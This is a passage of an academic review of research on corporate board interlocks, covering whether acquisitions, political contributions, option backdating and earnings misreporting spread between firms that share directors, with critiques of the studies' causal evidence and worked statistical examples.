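In *When do interlocks matter?*, Haunschild and Beckman (1998) returned to the number of acquisitions and asked when ties to other boards affect it more or less. They considered interlocks a credible source of information that takes little extra effort to use, since executives tend to trust directors and public companies must have them anyway. If interlocks matter because they provide information, a director's influence should shrink when executives can get that information elsewhere.

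Most of the alternatives to interlocks that Haunschild and Beckman studied weakened the influence of interlocks on acquisitions. When a firm's chief executive belonged to the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, the acquisitions of the firm's interlock partners had less effect on its own. According to a press release from Stanford Business School, where Haunschild and Beckman worked, membership of the Business Council, a similar group, also weakened the effect, and interlocks mattered less in large firms.

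Selection does not readily explain the Roundtable result, since there is no obvious reason why the similarity it produces would fade when the chief executive joins an association. But Roundtable members run very large companies, which often have their own staff to look for targets and several banks competing to advise them, so membership could partly be a proxy for these resources. The result would then still fit an explanation based on information, but it would be weaker evidence of what chief executives learn from one another.

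Coverage in the business press made interlocks more influential, whereas Roundtable membership made them less so. If interlocks only passed on news, press coverage should have made them redundant. Haunschild suggested that the press drew directors' attention to what their interlock partners were doing. A director's firsthand experience may also matter even after the news is public, as it seems to have with the poison pill.

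Press coverage may also reflect a common cause. Journalists write most about acquisitions when many companies are making them, and companies that share a director may be responding to the same boom or the same articles. Ruling this out would require checking whether firms also respond more strongly to well-publicized acquisitions by companies with which they share no director. If they do, the press is influencing them directly.

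Haunschild and Beckman also found that similar partners had more influence than dissimilar ones. They thought this was because executives compare themselves more readily with people in similar positions. This is weaker evidence of influence than the Roundtable finding, because similar firms tend to face the same opportunities and would often make acquisitions at the same time anyway.

Bilgili (2017), in *Exploring the Organizational Effects of Directors' Embeddedness in Board Networks*, used records of directors' backgrounds, committees and time served together, among other things, to infer how closely the members of each board were connected. When two companies shared a director, one company's earlier acquisitions had more influence on the other if that director was central in these networks. The average strength of connections on a board made no significant difference. The effect of the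 director's centrality would be expected if directors carry behavior between boards, because a director with many close colleagues is better placed to learn how one board reached its decision and to persuade the other. Similarity between the two companies would not predict this effect. However, companies that make many acquisitions may also give prominent roles to directors with experience of them, which could produce the same pattern.

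### The German study

*The Impact of Director Interlocks on Interorganizational Imitation in Germany* (Reuning-Elliot, 1997), a doctoral dissertation, did not reproduce the American result. Reuning-Elliot followed 193 German firms from 1982 to 1989, when acquisitions in Germany rose considerably. Neither her model of the number of acquisitions nor her model of whether a firm made any showed significant imitation through interlocks. Instead, the number of acquisitions a firm had already made predicted its later ones.

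She named differences in merger policy, cartel law, culture and co-determination (the German system of employee representation on boards) as possible reasons. Board structure seems especially relevant. A large German company has a management board that runs it and a separate supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers, and nobody may sit on both. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the employees' side has held half the supervisory board seats since the late 1970s. An executive who joins another company's supervisory board may therefore see an acquisition only after that company's managers have worked out the plan. Managers may also prefer not to discuss a purchase that threatens jobs in front of employee representatives, and settle it beforehand with the bankers and executives on the board. The director could then still learn about acquisitions, but fewer of the director's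 colleagues at either company would hear the discussion.

The study may also have been too small to detect an effect as large as the American one. Its 193 firms over eight years give at most 1,544 yearly observations, compared with 2,165 in the replication by Westphal and colleagues. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so if the German data were otherwise like the American data, the standard error would be 0.023 × √(2,165 / 1,544), or about 0.027. A true effect of 0.051 would then be 1.9 standard errors from zero, and a conventional two-sided test would detect it a little less than half the time. The real chance was probably lower, because the American estimate only just reached significance and such estimates tend to be too large.

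The effect may be the same in both countries. If Reuning-Elliot had estimated an effect of exactly zero with a standard error of 0.027, the gap between that and the American estimate would be 0.051, with a standard error of about 0.036, so it could easily be due to chance. The German study is a good reason not to assume that the American findings hold everywhere, but it is not strong evidence that German directors had no influence.

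Her finding about past acquisitions raises another difficulty. If a director persuaded a firm to make its first purchase in 1983, and that experience led to two more by 1988, the later purchases will appear to result from the firm's own history in a model that holds past acquisitions constant. But leaving past acquisitions out would be worse, since firms that buy often may simply share directors with other frequent buyers.

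### Copying a method instead of a decision

Westphal and colleagues proposed that directors may learn how another board makes decisions and use the same method at their own company, where it can lead to a different decision. They called this second-order imitation, and argued that researchers should have been looking for it rather than for first-order imitation, which is copying the decision itself, as when a firm adopts a partner's takeover defense.

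In their example, two tied firms in different industries each spend 4 percent of sales on research and development. One firm's competitors spend 12 percent, so it triples its spending to match them. A director of the other firm sees this and suggests that her company also compare itself with its competitors. Those competitors spend 1 percent, so her company cuts its budget by three quarters. The two firms end up 11 percentage points apart, even though one influenced the other. A researcher who looked only for matching decisions would conclude that the tie had no effect or had pushed the firms apart.

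Westphal and colleagues measured how much each company differed from others in its industry in business strategy, acquisitions and the share of the chief executive's pay that came from long-term incentives. Their measure of strategy combined advertising, research spending, overheads, debt and the age of plant and equipment. They then tested whether a company became more like its competitors after its interlock partners had become more like their own. They included the ties of both outside and inside directors, and controlled for trends in the industries of the company and its partners.

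The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. Coefficients in different rows or columns are in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Area in which partners moved toward their competitors | Focal firm: strategy | Focal firm: acquisitions | Focal firm: pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.208 (0.035) | 0.063 (0.034) | 0.027 (0.011) |
| Acquisitions | 0.059 (0.024) | 0.086 (0.030) | 0.010 (0.008) |
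| Pay | 0.676 (0.226) | 0.802 (0.346) | 0.231 (0.074) |

In each area, companies tended to move toward their competitors when their partners had moved toward theirs. Partners' movement in one area usually affected companies' movement in the others too, as one would expect if directors had learned a general method. The exception was that partners' acquisitions had no clear effect on pay. Westphal and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the effect of partners' strategy on acquisitions would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. For acquisitions, the simple correlation between partners' movement and the company's own was 0.23, so partners' movement accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the company's.

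"Second-Order Imitation: Uncovering Latent Effects of Board Network Ties" replicated Haunschild's finding of first-order imitation in acquisitions, but found none in the same companies' strategy or pay. Adding a measure of second-order imitation to the acquisitions model reduced the first-order coefficient from 0.051 to 0.032. It was no longer significant, while the second-order coefficient was. The paper concluded that Haunschild may have mistaken second-order imitation for first-order imitation.

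That claim is somewhat stronger than the results support. The standard error of the first-order effect rose from 0.023 to 0.035 when they added the new measure. With an error that large, even the original coefficient of 0.051 would not have been significant. The data are therefore consistent with second-order imitation explaining anywhere from little to all of Haunschild's effect.

Companies in industries with few acquisitions would provide a sharper test of whether firms copy their interlock partners or their competitors. During a merger wave, both kinds of imitation lead to more acquisitions, so they look alike. If its partners are buying companies but its competitors are not, a firm that copies its partners' decisions will buy more, while one that has learned from its partners to follow its competitors will hold back.

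Westphal and colleagues also surveyed the chief executives of 600 large companies and had usable data on 241 of them. They asked whether the company collected figures on what its competitors did, compared them with its own and planned changes to become more like them. Companies whose partners had moved closer to their competitors were more likely to report doing this, and companies that reported it later moved closer to their own competitors. Outside directors at 196 of the companies answered similar questions, and their answers agreed closely with those of the chief executives. Research in this field relies mostly on lists of directors, so evidence of how boards and managers made decisions is unusual.

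The study by Westphal and colleagues doesn't show where the method came from. A consulting firm that sells comparisons with competitors could have brought it to both companies, or a chief executive who already liked such comparisons could have recruited directors who did too. The main statistical model assumes that a company's unmeasured, lasting traits are unrelated to its partners' behavior, which would be false if chief executives recruited directors that way. Westphal and colleagues ran a standard test of this assumption and found no sign that it failed. Their results also held when they controlled for indirect interlocks through financial institutions and for shared institutional investors.

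### Directors with ties to the chief executive

The studies above treat a director's connections as a source of information or ideas. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) examined whether connections to the chief executive also make a director a worse monitor. They studied 2,083 companies from the S&P 1500 between 2000 and 2007. They counted a director and chief executive as connected if the two currently served together at another organization, had worked for the same company in the past, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. In the first case, both usually sat on the board of another company, forming a board interlock.

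Companies with more of these connections made more acquisitions, and investors reacted less favorably to those deals. Fracassi and Tate compared the change in the buyer's share price over the three days around each announcement with what would normally be expected. Bids by highly connected companies cost their shareholders an average of $473 million, which was $354 million more than bids by other companies. A few very large deals can dominate an average in dollars, but percentage returns were also lower for companies with more connected directors.

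Powerful chief executives were more likely to get connected directors appointed, so these companies might have made bad acquisitions under any board. To address this, Fracassi and Tate used the deaths and retirements of directors, which usually have little to do with the company's recent performance. The company's value rose when a connected director died or retired, and significantly more than when an unconnected director did. They also used deaths and retirements as an instrumental variable for connections, and again found that more connected boards made more acquisitions. Retirements are less convincing than deaths, since a chief executive's friend may decide to leave just as the chief executive is losing influence. The comparison with unconnected directors removes the general effects of retirement but does not correct for this timing.

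This causal evidence is stronger than any in the studies of imitation, but it concerns a different effect. Suppose the chief executive of company A and one of her directors both sit on the board of company B. Company B makes several acquisitions, and then company A makes some too. The chief executive may have picked up the idea at company B, or she may have wanted to make acquisitions all along and had a friend on her own board who didn't object. If she had wanted to all along, the friendship affected the decision, but company A would have bought just as much if company B had bought nothing, so the behavior didn't spread from one to the other.

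Weak monitoring alone does not explain Haunschild's finding that firms made more acquisitions when their partners had made more, because friendly directors would approve acquisitions whatever the partners did. It could explain the finding if companies with friendly boards tend to share directors. The acquisitions could also have led to the ties. Fracassi and Tate cite a 1998 study by Avery, Chevalier and Schaefer, which found that chief executives who make acquisitions are more likely than others to gain seats on outside boards. If the companies offering those seats are also frequent buyers, this would produce the same pattern.

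The losses that Fracassi and Tate linked to connected directors were concentrated in companies whose shareholders could not easily replace the board or accept a takeover bid. Stock exchange rules generally count these directors as independent if they have no job or significant business with the company. The share of independent directors had no significant relation to a company's value until Fracassi and Tate reclassified the connected ones as insiders.

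## Campaign contributions by companies and executives

A company's board has to approve a poison pill or a large acquisition, but it rarely votes on which candidates for Congress the company supports. American law bars corporations from giving their own money to federal candidates, but a company can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations, mostly from managers, and gives the money to candidates in the company's name. Executives or a committee of managers usually choose the candidates. An outside director on two boards may therefore be much less involved in either company's contributions than a chief executive who sits on another company's board.

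PACs have to report their contributions to the Federal Election Commission, so researchers can see dozens of choices by each company in every election. The sums are small, partly because the law limits them, so most researchers focus more on whom companies support than on how much they give. *Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025) calculated that between 1980 and 2018 the average company PAC gave to 39 members of the House of Representatives in each two-year election cycle, at an average of $2,165 each.

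### Comparing companies in pairs

To find out whether interlocked companies support the same candidates, researchers compare companies in pairs. Mizruchi (1993), in *Cohesion, equivalence, and similarity of behavior*, measured how alike two companies' contributions were with this formula:

similarity = *n*₁₂ / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Here *n*₁₂ is the number of candidates that both PACs supported, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each supported in total. If one PAC supports 100 candidates, another supports 25 and they have 10 in common, the similarity is 10 / √2,500, or 0.2. Two PACs that supported the same candidates have a similarity of 1. The measure ignores candidates that neither PAC supported. Hundreds of people run for Congress and most PACs give to only a few of them, so counting the candidates that neither supported would make almost every pair look alike.

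The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. Mizruchi argued that whether to count dollars depends on the question, citing a 1988 analysis of corporate political groupings by the sociologists Alan Neustadtl and Dan Clawson. Dollars are the right measure of how much companies affect elections, but researchers studying whether companies have the same political allies should look at who received the money.

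Statistical tests are harder with pairs of companies because the pairs overlap. Fifty-seven companies form 1,596 pairs, and each company appears in 56 of them. A company that has many interlocks and happens to support the most popular candidates can produce dozens of pairs that have both a tie and similar contributions. An ordinary significance test would count each of these pairs as separate evidence, although they all come from one unusual company.

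The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) is a test that allows for this. Suppose company A shares a director with each of companies B, C and D, but B, C and D share no directors with each other. The table shows how similar their contributions are.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |

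The three tied pairs have an average similarity of 0.5 and the three untied pairs average 0.2, so the gap is 0.3. To see how easily a gap this large could arise by chance, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Leave the table of similarities as it is.
2. Shuffle the company names on the matching table of ties, moving each company's row and column together. One company still has three ties and the others have one each, but it may no longer be A.
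3. Calculate the gap between tied and untied pairs again.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the names, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

Four names can be ordered in 24 ways. In six of them, A keeps its three ties and the gap is again 0.3. In the other 18, B, C or D has the three ties and the gap is −0.1. If B has them, for example, the tied pairs have similarities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.3, while the untied pairs average 0.4. A gap as large as the real one therefore appears in 6 of 24 orders, a probability of 0.25, far too high to rule out chance.

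A test that treated the six pairs as independent would give a much lower probability. There are 20 ways to place three ties among six pairs, and only one produces a gap of 0.3, so the probability would be 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But the three actual ties all belong to the same company, and 16 of those 20 ways break that pattern.

Dozens of companies can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so Mizruchi drew 1,000 orders at random. QAP corrects only for the overlap between pairs, so if interlocked companies made similar contributions because they were in the same industry, their similarity could still be statistically significant.

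### Companies that shared a bank

In 1989 Mizruchi published a study of the PAC contributions of 57 large American manufacturers in the 1980 elections. Most were among the three largest companies in their industries. Two companies' contributions were more similar if they were in the same industry, had headquarters close together, or had ties to the same financial institutions. Having plants close together made no such difference, although one would expect it to if companies mainly supported the politicians who represented their workers. The headquarters result fits better with the explanation that executives knew one another, but it could also occur if companies supported candidates from the area around their head offices.

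In a 1992 book, Mizruchi found that indirect interlocks through banks and insurance companies usually predicted similar political behavior among manufacturers better than direct interlocks between them did. He compared the two on five measures, four based on contributions and one on companies' testimony to congressional committees.

The 1993 article gives figures for 45 of the companies, which form 990 pairs. It counts the boards of the 50 largest commercial banks and the 20 largest life insurers as possible indirect links.

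| | Direct interlocks | Indirect interlocks through banks and insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per pair | 0.077 | 0.574 |
| Correlation with similarity of contributions | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Increase in similarity per tie, with both in the model | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| QAP probability | 0.236 | 0.006 |

The average similarity was 0.257, so each shared bank or insurer was associated with an increase of about a tenth of that average. The two kinds of tie together accounted for about 5 percent of the variation between pairs.

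Whether a shared bank mattered more than a shared director is less certain. Direct interlocks were rare in this sample, which makes their effect hard to estimate. If the QAP probabilities come from normal distributions, they imply standard errors of roughly 0.013 and 0.011, which puts the two estimates only about one standard error apart. The same pattern appeared in most of Mizruchi's other comparisons, but those used the same companies, so they add less evidence than five separate samples would.

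Mizruchi also found that two companies that were central in the interlock network tended to support the same candidates even if they had no ties to each other or to the same third company. When he controlled for how central both companies were, direct interlocks no longer predicted similar contributions, and neither did indirect interlocks through other manufacturers. The estimate for indirect interlocks through banks and insurers fell only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.023. He suggested that central companies play similar roles in the network. They may also have had the most business in Washington, and so the most reason to support the same powerful members of Congress.

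If shared banks did make companies' contributions more alike, it may have been because the companies depended on those banks for loans. Two manufacturers with the same bank might both support candidates its executives preferred. They might also copy each other to stay on good terms with the bank, as in Burt's argument about companies in equivalent positions. Mizruchi thought researchers could not tell these explanations apart without knowing the companies' motives, but that either way the companies would be acting out of dependence on the bank.

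The bank may instead have mattered mainly as a meeting place. According to Chu and Davis, by the 1960s banks were recruiting well-connected outside directors, such as the chief executives of prominent companies. An indirect interlock through a bank would often bring together two people who could each influence their own company's PAC. A direct interlock might consist of a retired executive who sat on both boards but did not choose which candidates either PAC supported. If so, the results are better evidence about which people met than about whether a direct tie is weaker than an indirect one. Researchers could test this by analyzing interlocks that involved a serving executive separately from the rest.

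### Executives' own donations

There is less doubt about who chose the candidate when a donation is personal. In a 2005 study, Burris compared the share of donations that 761 top executives gave to Republicans in 1980. That share differed by an average of 24 percentage points between executives who served on the same board, and by 34 points between pairs in general. Serving on the same board was much more strongly associated with similar giving than working in the same industry or state.

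Chu and Davis describe this as evidence that serving together caused executives to adopt similar patterns of giving. But data from a single year can't separate influence from selection.

A little selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose half of all executives give 84 percent of their donations to Republicans, the other half give 16 percent, and nobody influences anybody. Two executives chosen at random have different politics half the time, so the average gap between them is half of 68 points, or 34. If boards recruit so that colleagues have different politics only 35 percent of the time, the average gap between colleagues is 24 points.

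Boards could reach that figure without considering politics, because they tend to recruit people one of their directors already knows. Chu and Davis give the example of Vernon Jordan, a lawyer and civil rights leader who sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s. Almost every time he joined a new board, he had already served elsewhere with at least one of its directors. If people's acquaintances tend to share their politics, recruiting this way will bring together directors with similar politics.

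There is also evidence that people sort by politics when they choose where to work. Bertrand and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which the sorting of managers and workers made companies more polarized, and a 2023 study in which executives who joined a company with opposing politics received higher pay. These studies cover employees, and politics may matter less in the choice of a part-time board seat. Still, they make it harder to assume that the executives who shared boards in Burris's study were a random cross-section of business leaders. A better test would follow the same executives through several elections and compare their giving before and after they joined a board together.

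### Political unity on a thinner network

Chu and Davis used Burris's results to estimate how the thinning of the board network after 2000 might have changed executives' donations. They gave each of the 1,134 executives on S&P 500 boards in 1997 and the 768 in 2010 a random starting point that usually favored one party strongly. They then moved each executive's giving toward that of her board colleagues, weighting her own starting point ten times as heavily as theirs. They chose the starting points and the weight by trial and error so that the results for 1997 resembled Burris's findings.

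In the simulation for 1997, board colleagues differed by an average of 24 points, and random pairs by 37. In 2010 the gap between colleagues was 30 points, even though each tie had the same influence as in 1997. Executives had fewer colleagues to draw them toward the middle, so more of them gave almost everything to one party.

As in their simulation of the poison pill, Chu and Davis assumed that ties have an influence and did not test whether they do. They assigned the starting points at random, so colleagues in the simulation were no more alike than strangers until they began to influence each other. If like-minded executives had in fact joined the same boards, the weight Chu and Davis gave to colleagues would be too large, and losing ties would change donations less than they estimated. They didn't compare the results for 2010 with executives' actual donations.

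Company PACs, at least, seem to have remained fairly united. In *Interlock Globally, Act Domestically* (2017), the sociologist Josh Murray studied 127 interlocked companies from a list of the world's largest. According to a press release distributed by Newswise, the companies were either American or had American subsidiaries, and their PACs had contributed to open races for Congress, in which no incumbent was running. Corporate PACs tend to support incumbents of any political leaning, so contributions to open races are a better guide to what companies want.

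Murray found that American companies' PACs supported the same candidates more often if the companies' directors served on the boards of foreign companies. Interlocks between American companies did not predict this. When two corporate PACs contributed to the same race, they almost never supported opposing candidates. PACs might have been picking the likely winner, so Murray also looked at close races. The PACs were more united the more close races they entered, and ties to foreign boards again predicted this best.

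These results are some evidence that domestic interlocks no longer made companies' contributions more alike. The evidence that foreign boards did so is weaker. Companies whose directors sit on foreign boards are probably more international in other ways, and may support the same candidates because they want the same policies on trade and tax. They may also belong to the same trade associations, which can recommend candidates to members that share no director. Murray judged how united the companies were by comparing them with PACs devoted to a single ideological issue, which divided completely along party lines. Almost any group of companies would look united by that standard, since many companies give to both parties.

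### When an investor buys a large stake

Bertrand and colleagues compared companies' contributions before and after an institutional investor, such as a fund manager, bought a large stake, defined as at least 1 percent of a company's shares. Their data linked the PACs of 574 investors and 2,456 companies to the House members the PACs supported.

Before the purchase, the company was about 4.3 percentage points more likely to support a given House member if the investor's PAC also supported that member. After the purchase, it was about 5.6 points more likely. Bertrand and colleagues call this 1.3-point rise a 31 percent increase, which refers to the association between the two PACs' giving, not to the company's overall chance of giving. The estimate controls for any lasting similarity between investor and company, any change in how much either gave in total, and the general popularity of each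 House member in each election.

Investors might still have bought shares in companies whose politics were already moving toward their own. To address this, Bertrand and colleagues looked at purchases that followed changes to stock indexes. When a company joins an index such as the S&P 500, funds that track the index buy its shares regardless of its politics, so the purchase is close to a natural experiment. In these cases too, the company's chance of supporting a House member whom the investor supported rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with no sign of convergence before the purchase. The companies' lists of recipients also changed more around the purchase than the investors' lists did, which suggests that the companies were adjusting to the investors.

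Joining an index changes other things about a company, such as how closely analysts follow it. These changes are unlikely to explain the result, because general scrutiny gives a company no reason to favor the candidates that one particular investor supports. The index test is therefore much better evidence of influence than the correlations for 1980.

The main estimate has shrunk since an earlier draft. That draft, *Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), reported that a company's PAC became nearly twice as likely to support an investor's candidates after the investor bought a stake. Much of the change seems to come from how contributions were measured. The draft's main results used the logarithm of the dollar amounts, while the later version records only whether a PAC gave. With that simpler measure, the draft found an increase of 1 to 2.2 percentage points,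 similar to the later estimates. The results for sales of shares changed more. The draft found almost no effect when an investor sold its stake, but in the later version the two PACs' contributions became less alike. The finding about sales therefore deserves less confidence than the one about purchases.

Managers have good reason to please a large shareholder, whose votes can help decide who sits on the board and whether a proposal the managers oppose will pass. If this is why contributions converge, the effect should be larger when managers need votes. Bertrand and colleagues found that it was nearly four times as large in election cycles when the company faced at least one shareholder proposal. The investor may not need to tell managers whom to support, since its PAC's contributions are public.

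The investors' politics seem to have mattered more than the companies' business interests. The effect was twice as large for investors that gave mainly to one party as for those that split their contributions more evenly. Companies with more institutional ownership also gave less to members of the congressional committees that oversaw the issues they lobbied on.

In about 5 percent of the purchases, the investor also obtained a seat on the company's board. The two PACs' contributions then converged more than after a purchase alone. A director from the investor could tell managers directly which politicians the investor supports. But the index test does not cover this result, because joining an index does not give any investor a board seat. Investors that seek seats probably want more influence over the company than other investors do, and might have gained it without a seat, through meetings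 with managers. The seat also creates no board interlock if it goes to an employee of the investor who does not sit on the investor's own board.

The effect of ownership is a poor guide to what an ordinary interlock would do, because a director who represents a large shareholder is backed by that shareholder's votes. An outside director who sits on two boards can offer advice, but managers risk very little by ignoring her other company's political preferences. The effect of ownership may be a better guide to the influence of the banks in Mizruchi's study, which could have had power over both companies in a pair. In his 1989 results, political contributions were more similar if the companies had ties to the same financial institutions through share ownership as well as through directors. A bank that held shares in two manufacturers could have influenced both PACs even if the manufacturers'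 executives never met on its board.

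## Backdated options and other concealed practices

PAC contributions are public, so a company can copy another's without sharing a director with it. Outsiders could not copy stock-option backdating this way, because the companies that did it falsified their records. In *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009) examined whether shared directors helped backdating spread.

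A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a board grants its chief executive 100,000 options on June 30, when the shares trade at $100. Three weeks earlier they traded at $90. If the company reports the earlier date as the grant date, she can buy at $90, and her options start with a gain of $1 million. An option openly priced at $90 was legal, but the company had to disclose the discount, count it as an expense and give up a tax advantage.

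Companies could backdate options because they often reported grants several weeks after making them. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut the reporting deadline to two business days. The public learned of backdating in March 2006, when the *Wall Street Journal* described six companies whose executives had received options on implausibly favorable dates. By late 2007, investigators had looked into 141 companies.

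### Inferring the true date

Researchers can't see when a board actually made a grant, so they look for reported dates that are too favorable to be chance. Mohliver (2018), in *How Misconduct Spreads*, collected 56,761 grants to executives at 5,616 companies from the years before the practice became public. He flagged those priced at the stock's low for the month. Broadcom, a chip maker, dated one of these grants May 26, 2000, at $118 a share, and the grant later featured in a lawsuit.

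This method also flags honestly dated grants that happened to fall on the day of the month with the lowest share price. A month has about 21 trading days, so about 4.8 percent of honestly dated grants should fall on that day. In Mohliver's data, 7.5 percent of grants did. If every backdated grant was dated to the lowest price, roughly 3 percent of all grants were backdated, and more than half of the flagged ones were lucky. Mohliver believes that most flagged grants were backdated and argues that the lucky ones only add noise. But that noise makes it harder to detect influence between companies, because some of the companies counted as earlier adopters had not backdated.

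Estimates of how many companies backdated also vary. Mohliver cites research that puts the figure at 29 percent of listed American companies by late 2005. According to *Option Backdating*, an account of a 2006 draft by Bizjak and colleagues on the law blog SEC Actions, as many as half of the companies that issued options in the 1990s may have backdated them.

### What secrecy rules out

Bizjak and colleagues argue that companies are unlikely to have invented an undisclosed practice independently. Boards could read about poison pills in the press, but backdating was hidden. If companies with ties to backdaters start backdating sooner than others, someone with inside knowledge probably helped them.

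However, independent invention seems more plausible than this argument allows. Backdating required only a record of past share prices and a late reporting deadline, which any finance department had. Some managers and auditors also knew about the practice. Mohliver interviewed 17 who had worked in those years, and all of them knew colleagues who had either profited from a backdated option or advised others to backdate. Secrecy therefore kept companies from copying the practice from newspapers and company announcements, but they could still have learned it from auditors, lawyers or executives at other companies nearby.

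Bizjak and colleagues found that a company was more likely to begin backdating options if one of its directors sat on the board of a company that had already backdated them. The increase was about a third of the overall rate in their sample, so if 9 percent of companies would normally begin in some period, a shared director would add about 3 percentage points. Companies were also more likely to begin when their directors received options at the same time as the executives. Those directors themselves stood to gain from backdating, whether or not they had seen it at another company.

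Standard measures of weak oversight, such as a board with few independent directors or a chief executive who also chaired the board, had little relation to backdating. This is some evidence against selection, since companies that shared directors only because their boards were equally lax should have scored badly on these measures. But the measures are crude, because they can count a chief executive's friends as independent directors, as in Fracassi and Tate's study. *Corporate Governance and Backdating of Executive Stock Options* also associated interlocks among backdaters with more backdating, and it did find signs of conflict between managers and shareholders at these companies.

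Backdating was especially common in technology companies, which also share directors and advisers. It appeared in a wide range of industries, so habits within one industry can't explain all of it, but they could explain some of the similarity between companies with board ties.

### Neighbors, auditors and lawyers

Audia and Yao (2017), in *The Spatial Diffusion of an Invisible Corporate Practice*, studied backdating between 1981 and 2005 and found, contrary to Bizjak and colleagues, that it did not spread through board interlocks. Companies were more likely to backdate if others nearby had done so, provided that boards in the area shared many directors. Audia and Yao compare this with the pattern Davis and Greve found for controversial practices such as golden parachutes. An outside director would have found backdating just as awkward to recommend.

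The two studies may disagree partly because interlocks and location overlap. If many interlocks link companies in the same city, small differences in the sample or the model can change which of the two appears to matter. Bizjak and colleagues found that location also helped explain which companies began to backdate, as did having the same auditor.

Mohliver examined auditors by local office. Until July 2002, a company's option grant was 4.2 percentage points more likely to be priced at the month's low if all the clients of its local audit office had recently backdated than if none had. Backdating by clients of the same audit firm's other offices made no significant difference. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised the risks for auditors, the local relationship turned negative, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

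In *How Auditors Helped Spread Stock-Option Backdating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Mohliver argued that ties between executives poorly explained the spread of backdating because most executives who backdated knew little about accounting rules. Backdating also required falsifying several formal documents, including quarterly and annual reports. A director who brought the idea from another board would still have needed someone who could make these documents consistent.

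Companies that wanted to backdate options might have chosen lenient auditors, so Mohliver studied 476 companies that had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen, a large audit firm, lost its license in 2002. Those from Andersen offices with unusually many backdating clients were more likely to backdate later, even if their new auditors had few such clients. This suggests that they had learned the practice while they were Andersen clients. But the companies had still chosen their original Andersen office, so a lasting preference for lenient auditors could produce the same result.

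Mohliver's models contain no measure of board interlocks, so they don't show whether auditors spread backdating instead of directors or along with them. Dechow and Tan (2021), in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread*, found that the odds that a company backdated were 53 to 88 percent higher if its law firm had another client that backdated, over and above the effects of interlocks and location. They suggest that executives came to see backdating as acceptable when their lawyers told them that other companies did it. The higher odds support the objection about shared lawyers, although, as with the poison pill, a director could have recommended the law firm.

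### Restated earnings

Earnings management means using accounting choices to make profits look better than they are, sometimes in violation of accounting rules. Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010), in *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, a manuscript of a paper published in 2013, tested whether this also spreads through directors. They used restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as a sign of earnings management. They matched a US government list of 919 restatements between 1997 and June 2002 to data on directors, which left 118 cases in a sample of 2,403 companies.

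A restatement may come years after the misconduct. It may also be a good sign, since a director who has been through one could urge her other company to check its books. Chiu and colleagues therefore used news reports and company filings to find out when each company began to misreport. They counted a company as exposed in a given year if it shared a director with another that had begun to misreport in that year or the two years before. They then tested whether the exposed company began to misreport in the same year, and stopped counting it as a possible new case once it had.

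With controls for size, profits, governance, industry and year, the estimated chance of beginning to misreport was 1.96 percent for exposed firms and 0.98 percent for others (odds ratio 2.02). The estimate is imprecise because only 89 cases had complete data for this model. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. Even if transmission accounted for the whole effect, it would explain only about one case in seven, because 29 percent of the companies that misreported had such a tie when they began.

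The effect varied with the shared director's position at the focal firm. The table gives the coefficients as odds ratios, relative to a firm with no tie to a company that misreported.

| Position at the focal firm | Tie through a director in this position | Tie through other directors | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the audit committee | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.016 |
| Chair of the board | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.050 |
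| Chief executive | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.221 |
| Member of the audit committee | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.098 |

The audit committee oversees the accounts, so its chair is the director best placed to affect them. Chiu and colleagues concluded that a chief executive's tie had no significant extra effect, but their estimate for chief executives is about as large as the one for audit committee members and differs only in being less precise.

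They also concluded that honest accounting spreads. Each additional interlock lowered the odds of misreporting by about 4.5 percent when the number of ties to misreporting companies was held fixed, so five ties to clean companies would lower the odds by about a fifth. But the estimate was close to zero until they added controls for company characteristics, and even then its *p*-value was between 0.07 and 0.08. Larger companies tend to have many more interlocks, so the result depends on how well the model separates the effects of size and interlocks. The evidence in the manuscript is weak, though the published abstract still reports that ties to clean companies protect against misreporting.

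### Directors recruited for their tolerance

The result for audit committee chairs could arise without anything passing between boards. A careless chair may miss false accounts at both of her companies, and managers who plan to misreport may recruit her because she is careless. According to the published abstract, irregularities spread more strongly than errors. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, since a careless director should let through honest mistakes as well, but directors who tolerate abuse could still explain the result.

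Chiu and colleagues looked for signs that companies hired directors to help them misreport. If companies did this, the effect should have been stronger for directors who were new to the board, or who had joined after serving at a company that misreported. The researchers found no significant extra effect for either group, but with so few cases they could easily have missed one.

Chiu and colleagues' best test used timing. A director who tolerates abuse should be equally risky before and after her other company begins to misreport, while a director who learns from that company should become a risk only afterwards. They therefore added a variable for every year in which such a director served on the focal firm's board, including the years before her other company began. The coefficient on exposure fell only from 0.707 to 0.662, but its *p*-value rose to 0.12, so the data could not separate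 the two explanations. They write in their introduction that timing rules out this kind of matching, but the evidence better supports their abstract, where they concede that accounting for timing weakens the result.

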